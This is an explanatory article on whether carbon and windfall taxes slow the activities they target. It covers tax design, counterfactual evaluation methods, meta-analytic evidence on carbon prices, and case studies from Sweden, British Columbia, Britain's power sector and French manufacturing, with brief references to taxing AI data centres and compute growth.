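# Do carbon taxes and windfall taxes slow the activities they target?

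## What does it mean for a tax to slow an activity?

A carbon tax is a charge on each tonne of greenhouse gas that a firm or household emits. Some governments get a similar result from an emissions trading system, which caps total emissions and lets firms buy and sell permits to emit. Economists call the charge per tonne under either scheme a "carbon price". A windfall tax falls on gains that come from outside events, such as a jump in the price of oil, rather than from a firm's own effort. Governments tax carbon to reduce emissions, whereas they tax windfalls to raise money and would mostly prefer that oil production continue. Lawmakers have now begun to tax artificial intelligence as well. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) reports that in 2026 Virginia approved what appears to be the first American tax on data centres' electricity use. Whether such a tax slows anything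 depends on its design and on what "slow" means.

### Charges per unit and charges on profit

A tax changes a taxpayer's decision about how much of an activity to do only if doing a little less lowers what the taxpayer owes. Water bills work the same way. A household with a meter has a financial reason to take shorter showers because each litre it saves lowers the bill, while a household that pays a flat yearly fee has no such reason. Economists call the last small amount added or removed the margin.

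Suppose a baker is deciding whether to bake 100 or 120 loaves a day. The last 20 loaves would sell for $60 and cost $50 in flour and overtime, so they add $10 of profit. A tax of $1 a loaf adds $20 to the cost of those loaves, so the baker stops at 100. A 40% tax on profit takes $4 of the $10 and leaves $6, so the baker still bakes 120. More generally, a firm that earns profit π(q) from producing a quantity q keeps π(q) − tq under a tax of t per unit, and the best q falls as t rises. Under a profit tax at rate τ, it keeps (1 − τ)π(q), and the q that maximizes profit before the tax still maximizes it afterwards.

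A tax of the first kind, such as a carbon tax, is an excise, which is a charge on each unit of a particular good or input, whatever profit the seller makes. The neutral result for profit taxes is less robust than the baker example suggests. It requires taxable profit to equal true profit, net of every cost, including the return investors need before they will invest. Under real tax codes, the two often differ.

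Windfall taxes rest on a related idea, economic rent, which is income above the minimum needed to keep a resource or firm in its present use. For example, a homeowner near a stadium might be willing to let the driveway for as little as $10 but receive $40 on match days. The economic rent is $30. A tax of $20 still leaves the homeowner better off letting the driveway, so just as many cars park there. A tax of $35 leaves only $5, so the homeowner stops letting it. A tax can therefore raise a good deal of money without reducing the activity, provided that it takes only rent. This is difficult to ensure because tax offices cannot observe the minimum the homeowner would accept.

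A tax base is the quantity or value that a government taxes. For petrol duty the base is litres, and for a property tax it is usually the value of the house. The base matters because people respond to a tax by reducing its base, which may not be what lawmakers meant to reduce. Faivre and Cen give the example of a data centre, where a charge on electricity use encourages it to use less, while a charge on the capacity it reserves from the grid encourages steadier and more predictable demand. They also say that a tax on firms' profits from generative AI would raise money for redistribution but might do little to change how those firms gather data.

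### Charging for harm

The usual argument for taxing an activity to reduce it goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou, who wrote in 1920 about costs that fall on people outside a transaction, such as the harm from factory smoke. A factory pays for its coal and labour but not for the dirty air, so it makes more smoke than it would if it also had to pay for its neighbours' losses. A Pigouvian tax charges for such losses, ideally at a rate equal to the harm that one more unit of the activity does to others.

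Such a tax is meant to reduce the activity without eliminating it. If the activity is worth more to the factory than the harm it causes, the factory pays the tax and carries on, and by Pigou's reasoning it should. Critics object that firms may treat the tax as a fee for continuing to do harm. That fairly describes how the tax works, but whether it is a defect depends on whether money can offset the harm. A more practical problem is that nobody knows the harm per unit very precisely, and a rate set too low leaves too much of the activity in place.

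How much an activity shrinks at a given tax rate depends on its elasticity, the percentage change in quantity for a 1% change in price. Several American cities, for example, tax sweetened drinks by the ounce. A 2023 review, *Impact of soda tax on beverage price, sale, purchase, and consumption*, includes an estimate that one extra cent of tax per ounce cut households' monthly purchases of the taxed drinks by 12.2%. If the drinks had cost eight cents an ounce before the tax (an assumed figure) and shops had added the whole cent to the price, the price would have risen by 12.5% and the elasticity would be about −1. The share of a tax that shops add to the price is called the pass-through, and it is not always 100%. *Philadelphia Beverage Tax and Association With Prices, Purchasing, and Individual-Level Substitution* reports that prices in one Philadelphia pharmacy chain rose by slightly more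 than the tax.

A good's elasticity can depend on what caused its price to change. According to *Carbon Taxes and CO2 Emissions* (Andersson 2019), Swedish drivers cut their petrol purchases about three times as much in response to the country's carbon tax as to an equal change in the ordinary price. If that is right, forecasts of a tax's effect can be far off when they use an elasticity estimated from ordinary price changes.

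### Level, growth rate and delay

People who say that a tax slowed an activity may mean that the activity's level is lower than it would otherwise be, that its growth rate is lower, or that it reaches a given level later. The same tax's effect can look large by one of these measures and small by another.

A tax can change the level of an activity or the rate at which it grows or shrinks, and studies of California's tobacco programme have measured both. In 1988 the state's voters passed Proposition 99, which raised the cigarette tax by 25 cents a pack and funded anti-smoking campaigns. In *Synthetic Control Methods for Comparative Case Studies*, Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller (2010) estimate the effect on the level: by 2000, yearly sales were about 26 packs a head lower than they would have been without the programme. An earlier study that they cite, by Fichtenberg and Glantz, estimated the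 effect on the rate. Cigarette sales were already falling, and it found that the programme made them fall faster, by an extra 2.72 packs a year from 1989 to 1992 and an extra 0.67 packs a year from 1993 to 1997. A change in the rate accumulates into a change in the level, and these increments add up to about 14 packs by 1997. Abadie and colleagues, using a different method, estimate 24 packs for the same year.

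Delay is the extra time a growing activity takes to reach a given level because of the tax. Suppose an activity grows steadily at a continuous rate g, so that its size after t years is A·e^(gt), and suppose a tax cuts it once by a share c and then leaves the growth rate alone. The activity restarts from (1 − c)·A and gets back to A when e^(gt) = 1/(1 − c). Taking logarithms gives

delay = −ln(1 − c) / g

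The activity then also reaches every later level that much later than it would have on its old path. For a 10% cut, the numerator is 0.105. If the activity grows by 5% a year, g is about 0.049 and the delay is about two years. If it quadruples every year, g is about 1.39 and the delay is about four weeks.

Growth that fast is not hypothetical. The AI company Anthropic's spending on compute, the computing work that goes into training and running AI models, is growing about fourfold a year, according to a note of 18 November 2026 in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The same research group's dashboard, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), puts the growth of the compute behind the largest language models at fivefold a year since 2020. It puts the growth in the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter at 2.5-fold. The formula gives these delays for three sizes of cut:

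| Growth of the activity | 10% cut | 50% cut | 90% cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% a year | 2.2 years | 14 years | 47 years |
| 2.5-fold a year | 6 weeks | 9 months | 2.5 years |
| 4-fold a year | 4 weeks | 6 months | 20 months |
| 5-fold a year | 3.4 weeks | 5 months | 17 months |

Halving an activity sets its growth back by exactly one doubling time. The formula can't be used to estimate how large a cut a tax on compute would produce.

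The same arithmetic appears in epidemiology. After the alert over H1N1 influenza in 2009, air traffic to and from Mexico fell by about 40%. Bajardi, Poletto and colleagues (2011), in *Human Mobility Networks, Travel Restrictions, and the Global Spread of 2009 H1N1*, simulated the pandemic with and without that fall and found that it delayed the virus's arrival in other countries by less than three days on average. Even a 90% cut would have delayed it by only about two weeks. In the simple version of their model, the delay is the logarithm of the cut multiplied by the timescale on which cases grow, which for influenza is measured in days. The parallel with a tax is loose, because the restrictions reduced the number of travellers and not the outbreak itself, but in both cases the delay depends on the logarithm of the cut.

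The formula does not cover a tax that keeps growth down year after year. If growth drops from 5% to 4.5% (continuous rates), a level that was 20 years away becomes about 22 years away, and one that was 40 years away becomes more than 44. The further away the level is, the longer the delay. A tax that causes only a short delay can still have a large effect. Carbon dioxide builds up in the air, so emissions that stay 10% below their old path add a tenth less each year than they would have, however quickly that path is rising. Delay is the better measure when the concern is how soon a threshold will be reached and what people could do before then.

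### What would have happened anyway

All of these measures compare what happened with a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without the tax. The level of activity before the tax is an unreliable estimate, because other conditions may have changed since. *Impact evaluation in practice*, a World Bank handbook for evaluators, calls this kind of estimate a "counterfeit" counterfactual. In its example, rice farmers receive small loans for fertiliser, and a year later their yields have risen from 1,000 to 1,100 kilograms a hectare. The loans added more than 100 kilograms if there was a drought that year, because yields would otherwise have fallen, and less if the weather improved.

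Comparing emissions before and after a tax can overstate or understate its effect, as Sweden shows. Sweden introduced a carbon tax in 1991, and from 1990 to 2007 its greenhouse gas emissions fell by 9% while its economy grew by 48%. Andersson (2015), in *Cars, carbon taxes and CO2 emissions*, an early draft of the published study, warns against crediting the tax with that fall, because the two figures don't show what emissions would have been without it. In transport, which the tax covered in full, the same comparison makes the tax look ineffective. Emissions per person were 2.5 tonnes in 1989 and, on the draft's numbers, still about 2.45 in 2005. But Andersson estimates that they would have risen to about 2.8 without the carbon tax and a sales tax on fuel introduced in 1990.

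One way to build a counterfactual is difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in an untaxed place from the change in a taxed place over the same period. *Association of a Sweetened Beverage Tax With Purchases of Beverages* applies it to small independent shops in Philadelphia, which taxed sweetened drinks, and Baltimore, which did not. Purchases of the taxed drinks fell by about 6 ounces a customer in Philadelphia relative to Baltimore, or 41.9%. The method relies on what economists call parallel trends, the assumption that without the tax, the taxed group would have changed by the same amount as the untaxed group (*A primer on optimal transport for causal inference with observational data*, 2025).

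That assumption can be applied to units or to percentages. Suppose sales drop from 100 to 80 in a taxed city and from 50 to 45 in an untaxed one. The tax removed 15 units if both cities would have lost the same number without it, but 10 if they would have lost the same percentage. There is usually no logical reason to prefer one scale, as *What makes a study design quasi-experimental?* (2025) points out, and in most applications the choice changes the answer. The estimate also depends on the comparison area. Among the Philadelphia estimates in the 2023 soda-tax review, those that use Baltimore run from about 39% to 50%, while one that uses the surrounding metropolitan area gives 8.3%. Differences in data and shops may explain part of that gap. Neighbouring areas are a problematic comparison regardless, because some shoppers cross the city line to avoid the tax, which is a form of leakage.

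Synthetic control replaces the single comparison with a weighted average of several places. The researcher picks weights so that the average closely tracks the taxed place in the years before the tax, then uses the gap that opens afterwards as the estimate of the tax's effect. Abadie and colleagues could not use the rest of the country as the comparison for California, because cigarette sales there had followed a different course since the late 1970s. Their synthetic California is about one third Utah, with the rest made up of Nevada, Montana, Colorado and a small share of Connecticut, and it follows the real state's sales closely from 1970 to 1988. Andersson's synthetic Sweden is 38% Denmark, with Belgium and New Zealand the next largest shares.

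To judge whether the gap could be chance, researchers repeat the exercise on places that had no such tax. Abadie and colleagues did this for 38 other states. Relative to how well the blend had fitted beforehand, none showed a gap as large as California's, and the probability of that happening at random is 1 in 39. With fewer comparisons, the test can provide only weaker evidence. When Andersson dropped the countries that fitted badly, nine remained, and Sweden's gap was the largest. That gives a probability of 1 in 10, as *Orthogonalized Synthetic Controls* (2025) notes, which is the lowest possible with nine comparison countries. *Synthetic Control Misconceptions* (2026) also lists among common errors the belief that a close fit before the tax can settle which version of the method to trust.

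Neither method separates a tax's effect from the effects of other changes in the same place at the same time. Proposition 99 brought media campaigns and a wave of local smoking bans along with its 25-cent tax, so the estimated reduction of 26 packs reflects all three. In Sweden, the 25% sales tax on fuel came in only a year before the carbon tax. Andersson estimated the combined effect of the two taxes at almost 11% in both the draft and the published article, but attributed less than half of it (4.9 percentage points) to the carbon tax in the draft and more than half in the published article.

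## How much have carbon prices cut emissions?

In most places where researchers have measured the effect, a carbon price has cut emissions by roughly 4 to 15% compared with what they would otherwise have been. Most of those prices were low, so the evidence is much better on whether carbon pricing works at all than on what a high price would do.

*Direct carbon pricing covers nearly one third of global emissions* (World Bank, 2026) counts 87 carbon taxes and emissions trading systems, which together cover just over 29% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. In 2010, carbon prices covered only 7% of carbon dioxide emissions (Our World in Data, *How much are people across the world paying for their carbon emissions?*). The average price is nearly $21 a tonne, about double its level ten years ago, and the schemes raised more than $107 billion for governments in 2025. Prices are highest in Europe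 and Central Asia, where they average $68 a tonne (H2 Bulletin, *Global carbon pricing revenues top US$107bn as ETS markets strengthen*).

A carbon price of $21 a tonne adds only about 5 cents to the cost of a litre of petrol, because burning a litre releases about 2.3 kilograms of carbon dioxide. Coal releases far more carbon dioxide for each dollar spent on it, so the same carbon price raises a coal plant's fuel bill by a much larger percentage.

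### What 80 evaluations found

Döbbeling-Hildebrandt, Miersch and colleagues (2024) statistically combined the results of many carbon pricing studies in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of ex-post evaluations*, which covers more than twice as many evaluations as any earlier review. Their search of five databases in March 2022 returned 16,748 articles. To avoid reading every abstract, they used an algorithm that put the articles most likely to be relevant first, and they stopped when they were 90% confident of having found at least 90% of the relevant studies. They then read the promising ones in full. They included only studies that estimated the causal effect of a carbon price on the amount emitted, not on emissions per unit of output, which can fall even when total emissions rise.

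The researchers included 80 articles, with 483 separate estimates for 21 schemes. They converted each estimate into the percentage difference between actual emissions and what emissions would have been without the carbon price. On average, emissions were 10.4% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.9 to 11.9%. This average excludes 13 estimates that covered only emissions from coal, which can fall much more than total emissions when a power company switches from coal to gas.

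The cut was statistically significant for 17 of the schemes, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce one that large. These cuts ranged from about 5% for British Columbia's carbon tax to about 21% for the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative, a permit scheme for power stations in the north-eastern United States. The estimates were 7.3% for the EU's trading system and 13.1% for China's eight regional pilot schemes.

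Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues judged that 46% of the studies had a medium or high risk of bias, usually because the comparison group was a poor match or the study ignored other policies that started at the same time. Leaving those studies out shifted the estimates for some schemes by up to five percentage points but hardly changed the overall average. The lowest estimates, for South Korea, Switzerland and Australia, came entirely from studies with a high risk of bias, so they are weak evidence that carbon pricing failed there.

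### Publication bias

A poor comparison group can make an estimate of the emissions cut too high or too low, but publication bias usually makes it too high. Researchers and journals tend to prefer statistically significant results, so studies without them are more likely to go unpublished.

Suppose a carbon tax cuts emissions by 5%, and twenty teams study it using noisy data, so their estimates are typically off by five percentage points. By the usual standard, an estimate must be about twice its typical error to count as significant, so only the teams that happen to find a cut of about 10% or more will get a significant result. If journals publish only those results, readers will conclude that the tax is at least twice as effective as it is. With more precise estimates, typically off by one point, nearly every team would find a significant effect, and the published average would be close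 to 5%.

To correct for this, Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues limited their meta-analysis to estimates precise enough to have at least an 80% chance of detecting a 10.4% cut in emissions, the average from the full sample. This requires a standard error of about 3.7 percentage points or less, and only 142 of the 470 estimates qualified. The average cut among those was 6.8%, with a confidence interval of 5.6 to 8.1%, and the range across schemes fell from 5–21% to 4–15%.

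Even 6.8% may be a little high. The test for precision based its cutoff on the uncorrected average. If the true figure is nearer 6.8%, the cutoff should have been stricter, at a typical error of about 2.4 percentage points, so some exaggerated estimates probably passed.

If every scheme now in force had cut the emissions it covers by 6.8%, world emissions would be about 2% lower than with no carbon prices, which is small relative to the whole problem. This is only a rough guide, since most schemes have not been evaluated. If emissions were growing by 1.5% a year, they would take just under five years to return to their previous level after a one-off cut of 6.8%.

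### A total or a yearly rate?

An earlier review seems to find a much smaller effect. Green (2021), in *Does carbon pricing reduce emissions?*, collected 37 studies and concluded that carbon prices generally cut emissions by between 0 and 2% a year. Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues call their estimates "substantially larger" than Green's 0 to 2%, but in that comparison they don't mention that Green's figure is annual.

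Their 10.4% is the total gap between actual and counterfactual emissions over the years each study covers, while Green's figure is an annual rate. If a carbon price pushes emissions 1% further below their old path every year, the gap is about 8% after eight years. At 2% a year, it is about 15%. Green's range therefore implies a cut of between zero and about 15% over eight years. That includes both the 10.4% and the corrected 6.8%, so the two reviews disagree much less about the size of the effect than their headline numbers suggest.

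Some of Green's yearly rates are also too low. Bayer and Aklin (2020), one of the 37 studies, estimated that the EU's trading system cut total EU emissions by 3.8%, or 1.2 billion tonnes, between 2008 and 2016. Green acknowledges that this figure "cannot be readily averaged" but divides it by eight to get about 0.5% a year. The 3.8% is a share of the EU's emissions over the whole period, about 32 billion tonnes, so emissions in an average year were already 3.8% lower than they would have been without the system. Dividing by eight makes the effect look far smaller. The system covers only about 45% of EU emissions, and the cut in those emissions is about 8%, close to the 7.3% in the meta-analysis.

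Andersson estimates that Sweden's carbon tax made transport emissions 6.3% lower in an average year than they would have been without it. This figure can be mistaken for a yearly rate of decline. Green's table lists it as 6.3% "per year", and the American Economic Association, in a summary, describes emissions as dropping by 6.3% annually from 1990 to 2005. Fifteen years of such drops would have removed more than 60% of emissions, but Swedish transport emissions per person hardly changed.

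Once the estimates are in the same units, the remaining disagreement is mostly about whether such cuts are enough. Green compares them with an estimate that the average G20 country would have to cut emissions by 11.3% a year to limit warming to 1.5°C. By that standard, an average carbon price achieves, in total, about one year of the required cuts. This is a fair reason not to rely on carbon prices like those governments have tried so far, but it doesn't show that those prices failed to reduce emissions.

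### Sweden's transport emissions

Sweden has one of the few carbon taxes that have been high for a long time. It began in 1991 at $30 a tonne and rose to $44 in 2000, $109 in 2004 and $132 in 2017, then the highest in the world. But power stations paid nothing on the fuel they burned for electricity, and from 1993 industry paid a quarter of the general rate because the government worried about foreign competition. Andersson therefore studied transport, which paid the full rate and produced close to 40% of the country's carbon dioxide.

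The reliability of a synthetic Sweden depends on the countries used to build it. Andersson started with 24 other countries, nearly all rich, and removed those that had taxed carbon in transport or made large changes to fuel taxes, including Finland, Norway and Germany. Andersson also removed Austria and Luxembourg, where fuel purchases by foreign drivers distort the figures. The synthetic Sweden built from the remaining 14 countries differed from the real one by less than 2% on average between 1960 and 1989. When Andersson reran the analysis as if the taxes had begun in 1970 or 1980, the two did not diverge.

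A simpler difference-in-differences comparison with the same 14 countries gives a cut of 8.1% for the carbon tax and sales tax together, against 10.9% with the synthetic control. The 10.9% figure is probably more accurate, because Sweden's transport emissions grew twice as fast as the group's average during the 1980s. This violates the parallel-trends assumption of difference-in-differences and would hide part of the taxes' effect.

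The gap widened only slightly, from 11.5% in 2000 to 12.5% in 2005, although the carbon tax more than doubled. The government cut its separate energy tax on petrol over the same period, so the total tax on a litre stayed about flat. A country's carbon tax rate can therefore be a poor guide to how much more its drivers are paying.

To separate the effect of the carbon tax from that of the sales tax, Andersson used petrol sales from 1970 to 2011 to estimate how drivers respond to each part of the price. Andersson then simulated emissions with the sales tax but no carbon tax, and attributed the 6.3% cut, or about 1.5 million tonnes a year, to the carbon tax alone. This split depends on the estimate that drivers respond more strongly to the carbon tax. If they respond equally to both taxes, the carbon tax accounts for less of the cut and the sales tax for more.

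Sweden also had a recession just as the taxes took effect. Its economy shrank by 6% between 1990 and 1993, which would have reduced driving even without the taxes. But the recession alone would not easily explain why the gap kept growing for a decade after the economy stabilised.

The larger doubt is whether other countries would see the same result. Norway also introduced a carbon tax in 1991, with a higher initial rate on petrol than Sweden's. The estimated cut in Norwegian transport emissions, using the same method, is only 2.4%, too small to distinguish from chance. The method doesn't give a clear estimate for Sweden's total emissions, because no blend of other countries matches them closely enough in the years before the tax.

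### British Columbia

British Columbia's tax covered much more of its economy. The province introduced it in 2008, and by 2012 it had reached 30 Canadian dollars a tonne and applied to about three-quarters of greenhouse gas emissions. *British Columbia's revenue-neutral carbon tax* (Murray and Rivers, 2015) reviewed the early evidence and estimated that the tax had cut emissions by 5 to 15%. Some of that evidence came from simulations, which predict an effect from assumed elasticities rather than measuring it. Green cites a later study by Metcalf (2019) that used difference-in-differences and found a cut of 5 to 8%.

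Pretis (2022), in *Does a Carbon Tax Reduce CO2 Emissions?*, found that British Columbia's carbon tax reduced emissions from transport but had not yet led to a large, statistically significant fall in the province's total. An earlier version of the abstract, which the economics blog Marginal Revolution quoted in a 2019 post with the same title, lists cuts of 5% in transport, 5% in buildings, 3% in waste processing, and 11% in light manufacturing, construction and forestry.

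The tax reduced emissions in many sectors of British Columbia's economy, and it may also have reduced the province's total, even though the change in the total was not statistically significant. A province has few very large emitters, and when one closes or expands, the total can change enough to hide a cut of a few per cent. The average reduction for British Columbia in the meta-analysis is 5.4%, with a confidence interval of 1.2 to 9.6%. An effect near the bottom of that range would be very hard to detect in one province's total.

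Most evaluations start from the date of a policy and test whether emissions changed afterwards. Pretis also did the reverse, searching emissions data from Canada's provinces for large, sudden breaks and then looking for their causes. The breaks he found came from plant closures and efficiency improvements in heavy industry in provinces without a carbon tax. He traced none of them to carbon taxes or trading schemes. The closures complicate comparisons between provinces, because falling emissions in the untaxed ones make British Columbia's tax look less effective than it was. Pretis concludes that existing carbon prices are probably too low to have had much effect so far.

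Air pollution provides some indirect evidence that carbon prices cut emissions. Engines and furnaces give off fine particles as well as carbon dioxide, and Sileci (2023), in *Carbon Pricing with Regressive Co-benefits*, found that British Columbia's carbon tax cut fine-particle emissions by 5.2 to 10.9%. This fits with people burning less fuel, though carbon dioxide emissions may not have fallen by the same percentage.

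### Do higher prices produce larger cuts?

If low prices explain small effects, the schemes with the highest prices should show the largest cuts. In the meta-analysis they don't. The average prices here are in 2010 dollars and cover the years that the studies examined:

| Scheme | Average price per tonne | Average cut, before correction |
|---|---|---|
| Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative | $3 | 21% |
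| Chinese pilot schemes | under $8 | 13.1% |
| British Columbia | $18 | 5.4% |
| EU trading system | $20 | 7.3% |

Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues tested this formally. They ran a very large number of regressions with different combinations of possible explanations and calculated the probability that each explanation belonged in the model. The probability for the carbon price was 9%, well below the 50% they required. The sectors covered also fell short, as did the choice between a tax and a trading system, although Green had concluded that taxes tend to do better. The explanation that mattered was which scheme a study looked at. When the researchers removed that information, the price became important, but higher prices were associated with smaller cuts, the opposite of the expected effect.

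Raising a carbon price may still cut emissions, because about 91% of the variation in price in the data is between schemes, and schemes differ in many other ways. China had cheaper ways to cut emissions than Europe did, and fewer existing energy taxes. A new scheme may also signal that the government is now serious about emissions, and firms' belief that it was seems to explain some of the cut in Guangdong province. In the United States, the north-eastern scheme started at about the same time as the shale gas boom, which made it cheap to replace coal with gas. A price of $3 a tonne is unlikely to have caused a 21% cut on its own, and correcting for publication bias lowers the estimate for that scheme.

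The better test is whether emissions fall further when a scheme raises its price. Only 9% of the variation in the data comes from such changes, too little for the meta-analysis to measure their effect. Individual studies find that emissions fell further as prices rose in Sweden and Britain and as the EU tightened its system. Similarly, the meta-analyses that Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues cite find that a 1% rise in fuel prices reduces fuel consumption by 0.31 to 0.85% in the long run.

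Assuming petrol costs $1.50 a litre, a carbon price of $21 a tonne adds about 3%. Based on these elasticities, drivers would eventually buy roughly 1 to 3% less. Sweden's price of $132 a tonne would add about 20% and cut purchases by perhaps 6 to 15%. The cuts would be larger if drivers respond more strongly to a tax than to an ordinary price rise, as Andersson found. They could also be much larger where a cleaner substitute is available, as gas was when Britain's carbon charge helped it displace coal in power stations.

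Green doubts that high prices would solve the problem, partly for political reasons. When Green wrote, half of the world's 61 carbon pricing schemes charged less than $10 a tonne after decades of experience, which suggests that voters and industries will not accept much more. The average price is now $21, double its level a decade ago, but still far below the $50 to $100 that Green gives as a conservative estimate of the harm from a tonne of carbon dioxide by 2030.

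The other reason is that countries with high prices have also seen modest cuts, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Green pairs Finland's 2019 transport fuel tax of $68 a tonne with estimated cuts of 0 to 1.7%, but the two studies behind those estimates use data that end in 2004 and 2008. The average price in the meta-analysis's Finnish studies was only about $6.

Very few studies evaluate high carbon prices. Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues found fewer than ten that covered schemes with an average price above $30. Their search ended in March 2022, and *Carbon pricing works*, a press release from PIK, the Potsdam climate institute where several of the researchers work, says the results do not reflect the recent sharp rise in prices. The estimate for the EU system comes from years when a permit cost about $20, so it does not measure the effect of the much higher prices that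 European firms have paid since.

### Exemptions, other policies and missing schemes

Many firms in carbon pricing schemes do not pay the advertised price on most of their emissions. In its first years, South Africa's carbon tax exempted 60 to 95% of a firm's emissions, so a firm with the 95% allowance paid, on average, a twentieth of the official rate. Such exemptions help explain why some carbon prices have done little to cut emissions, and the same rate would probably do more without them.

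A firm that receives a fixed number of free permits in a trading system can sell any it does not use, so it still gains by emitting one tonne less. The free permits save the firm money, but its incentive to cut each additional tonne is the same as if it had bought them. That incentive weakens only if the number of free permits depends on how much the firm emits or produces.

Trading systems have also let firms buy offsets, which pay for cuts elsewhere, instead of cutting their own emissions. The EU once allowed offsets to supply up to half of its required reductions. Most came from a United Nations programme for projects in poorer countries, and Green cites an estimate that 73% of that programme's credits for 2013 to 2020 were unlikely to represent real, additional cuts. Part of the effort therefore went into projects abroad, which did not count towards the measured cuts in European emissions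 and, where the credits were worthless, did not reduce emissions anywhere.

Other policies push the estimates up. Governments that tax carbon also tend to subsidise wind farms and set efficiency standards, and a study that compares them with less active governments may attribute the combined effect to the tax. The scheme in the north-eastern United States also funded energy efficiency, so its effect includes more than that of the permit price. Green, citing Cullenward and Victor, argues that regulation accounts for most of the reduction in places where emissions have fallen. In the meta-analysis, however, the average barely changed when the researchers dropped the studies that didn't control for such policies, which partly answers these objections.

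About 70% of the studies in Green's review are about Europe, which has experienced tax offices and regulators, so carbon prices might work less well in countries without them. But 35 of the 80 articles in the later, wider search examine the Chinese pilots, where the estimated cuts are larger than in Europe. The researchers found no evaluation of 18 of the 38 schemes that existed by 2015. Nobody knows whether those schemes did better or worse than the ones that were studied, so the average may not apply to them.

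## Do taxed firms do less, or do the same thing more cleanly?

A firm can lower its carbon tax bill by producing less, by running its existing equipment differently, or by installing something cleaner. Where researchers have looked closely, firms have mostly changed how they produce, and it has been hard to detect any loss of output. To separate these responses, economists start from an identity:

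emissions = output × emissions per unit of output

Suppose a glassworks makes 1,000 tonnes of glass a year and emits half a tonne of carbon dioxide for each, or 500 tonnes in all. After the government taxes carbon, the firm makes 950 tonnes of glass, which alone would bring its emissions down to 475 tonnes. It also tunes its furnace, cutting emissions to 0.46 tonnes per tonne of glass, and later buys a better furnace that cuts them to 0.40. It now emits 380 tonnes. Of the 120 tonnes it has saved, 25 come from making less glass, 38 from the tuning and 57 from the new furnace. (The split changes slightly if the steps come in a different order.)

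For the climate, all 120 tonnes count equally, and the tax has cut the harm by 24%. But it cut glass production by only 5%, which matters if the government wanted less glass. A carbon tax can therefore succeed while the activity that causes the emissions continues at nearly the same level. The meta-analysis's average cut of 6.8% is in emissions, so it doesn't show how much production fell.

### Britain's switch from coal to gas

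British power stations already needed EU permits for their emissions, but in early 2013 a permit cost only about €5 a tonne. That April the government added the Carbon Price Support, a carbon tax on fuel burned for electricity. The rate began at about £5 a tonne and reached £18 in April 2015, where the government froze it. Between 2012 and 2017, coal's share of British electricity fell from 40% to 7%, and the power sector's emissions fell by 57%.

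The tax worked by changing which power stations were cheapest to run. In a competitive electricity market, the stations with the lowest running costs run first, and the others run only when demand requires them. British coal plants emit about 0.89 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour and gas plants about 0.4, so a tax of £18 a tonne adds about £16 to the cost of a megawatt-hour from coal but only £7 to one from gas. Gas now runs first if coal was cheaper by less than £9 per megawatt-hour; otherwise the order stays the same and the tax has little immediate effect. Switching from coal to gas cuts emissions per megawatt-hour by 55% while supplying customers with the same electricity.

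*Carbon Pricing and Power Sector Decarbonisation* (Leroutier, 2021) estimates how much of the fall was due to the tax by comparing the UK with a synthetic UK, a weighted average of other EU countries that is about half Ireland and a quarter Slovakia. Power stations in those countries paid the same permit price and faced the same EU air-quality rules, but did not pay the British tax. The paper estimates that the tax made British power emissions 20 to 26% lower in an average year from 2013 to 2017. The 20% figure excludes the effects of other British policies, mainly a subsidy for converting coal units to biomass, and allows for the possibility that the tax raised emissions in the comparison countries.

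Leroutier attributes roughly a third of the lower estimate to plants that stayed open and probably burned less coal, and another third to the closure of several high-emitting plants. The rest came from plants that were already due to close under the air-quality rules but seem to have closed sooner because of the tax. Lower demand and higher imports contributed little. Demand had been falling since 2005, well before the tax, and net imports rose from 2% to 5% of consumption.

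Gugler, Haxhimusa and Liebensteiner (2023), in *Carbon pricing and emissions*, estimated the tax's effect from the timing of its increases instead of using a comparison country. The rate jumped at midnight on 1 April in three successive years, and generators could not avoid the increases by producing electricity early, because it could not be stored on that scale. The researchers compared each plant's hourly output before and after each jump, allowing for demand, the season and the supply of renewable power. They estimate that the tax cut emissions by 38.6 million tonnes within three years. Emissions from coal fell by 43.6 million tonnes, while those from gas rose by 5 million as gas plants replaced some of the coal power. At the emission rates above, though, that much extra gas would replace only about a quarter of the lost coal power, so other sources or lower demand probably accounted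 for much of the rest.

A third estimate looks far smaller than the 26% that Gugler and colleagues report. Abrell, Kosch and Rausch (2021), in *How Effective Is Carbon Pricing?*, trained a machine-learning model to predict each plant's output from fuel prices, demand and other conditions, then ran it with and without the tax. They found that the tax cut emissions by 6.2% between 2013 and 2016.

These percentages exaggerate the disagreement because they have different denominators. The 26% is a share of roughly one year's emissions, while the 6.2% is a share of four years' emissions, or about 26 million tonnes. Abrell and colleagues also assumed that the tax caused no plants to close, so they describe their result as a likely lower bound. Leroutier's total is much larger, at 143 to 191 million tonnes over five years. It includes closures and runs to 2017, when the gap was widest, but it may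 also include British changes unrelated to the tax. The size of the effect is quite uncertain, although all three methods find that the tax cut emissions.

The response was fast because Britain already had gas plants that sat idle part of the time. Generators only had to change the order in which they ran their existing plants, and no new gas plants opened during the period Gugler and colleagues studied. By contrast, a driver who wants to stop buying petrol usually has to replace the car first, and a household that heats with oil has to replace the boiler.

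Other countries could repeat this switch from coal to gas. Misum's *Carbon pricing and power sector decarbonization in the UK*, a summary from the research centre that published Leroutier's paper, says many European countries have enough idle gas capacity to eliminate coal. But once a country's coal plants have closed, further cuts require something cleaner than gas, which may mean building new capacity.

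### French manufacturers

Manufacturers rarely have a spare, cleaner factory to switch to, so they are a harder test of whether firms can cut emissions without cutting output. In *Does Pricing Carbon Mitigate Climate Change?*, Colmer, Martin and colleagues (2024) studied French manufacturing firms from 1996 to 2012, which includes the first eight years of the EU's emissions trading system.

The system covers boilers and other combustion plant above a threshold of 20 megawatts, which applies to each site and not to the whole firm. A firm with one site of 25 megawatts and another of 5 is in the system, while a firm with two sites of 15 is not, although both have 30 megawatts in total. The researchers used this rule to find fairly similar firms inside and outside the system. They paired 149 firms in the system with firms outside it that were in the same industry and had similar emissions, staff,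 capital and imports in 2000. They then used difference-in-differences to compare how the firms in each pair changed.

Before 2005 the two groups moved together. After that, the firms in the system emitted 14% less than their partners in 2005–07 and 16% less in 2008–12, relative to the difference in 2000. The researchers found no significant change in jobs or in value added, which is a firm's revenue minus the cost of its materials.

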